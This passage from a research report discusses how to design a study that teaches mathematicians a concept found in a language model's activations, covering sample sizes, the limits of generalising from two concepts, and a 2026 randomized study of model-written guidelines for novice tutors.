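The design with two concepts reduces this problem by comparing each person's results on the concept they studied with their results on the other one, so differences in general ability cancel out. If people differed only in general ability, and the teaching helped everyone equally, about 14 mathematicians in total could be enough to detect a difference between 25% and 46%. But people learn at different rates and have different specialities, so 30 would be a safer target, and detecting a smaller difference would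 still require many more.

A significant result would also apply only to the two concepts in the study. If thirty mathematicians learned one useful idea, that would show that people can learn a concept from a language model, but not what share of its concepts they can learn. Researchers would have to repeat the study with other concepts to estimate that share.

### No completed case so far

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have found a new concept in a general-purpose language model's activations and then taught it to people. This is based on searches of the preprint literature, which could have missed a case reported only by a company or newspaper.

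The closest study found is *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), which deals with tacit knowledge, the know-how that experts use but have trouble putting into words. A language model wrote guidelines meant to capture how experienced tutors respond to students' mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned novice tutors to read different versions of the guidelines. Each novice replied to five conversations that ended with a student's mistake, and the researchers assessed how useful and caring the replies were.

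This randomized study covers the last two steps, putting knowledge into words and teaching it to people. But the knowledge came from human experts, so the study could not show that a model contained anything new to teach. The model was used only as a writer, and nobody looked for a concept in its activations. A mathematics project could use the same design, replacing the tutors' guidelines with a description of a candidate concept and the quality ratings with proofs of unseen lemmas.
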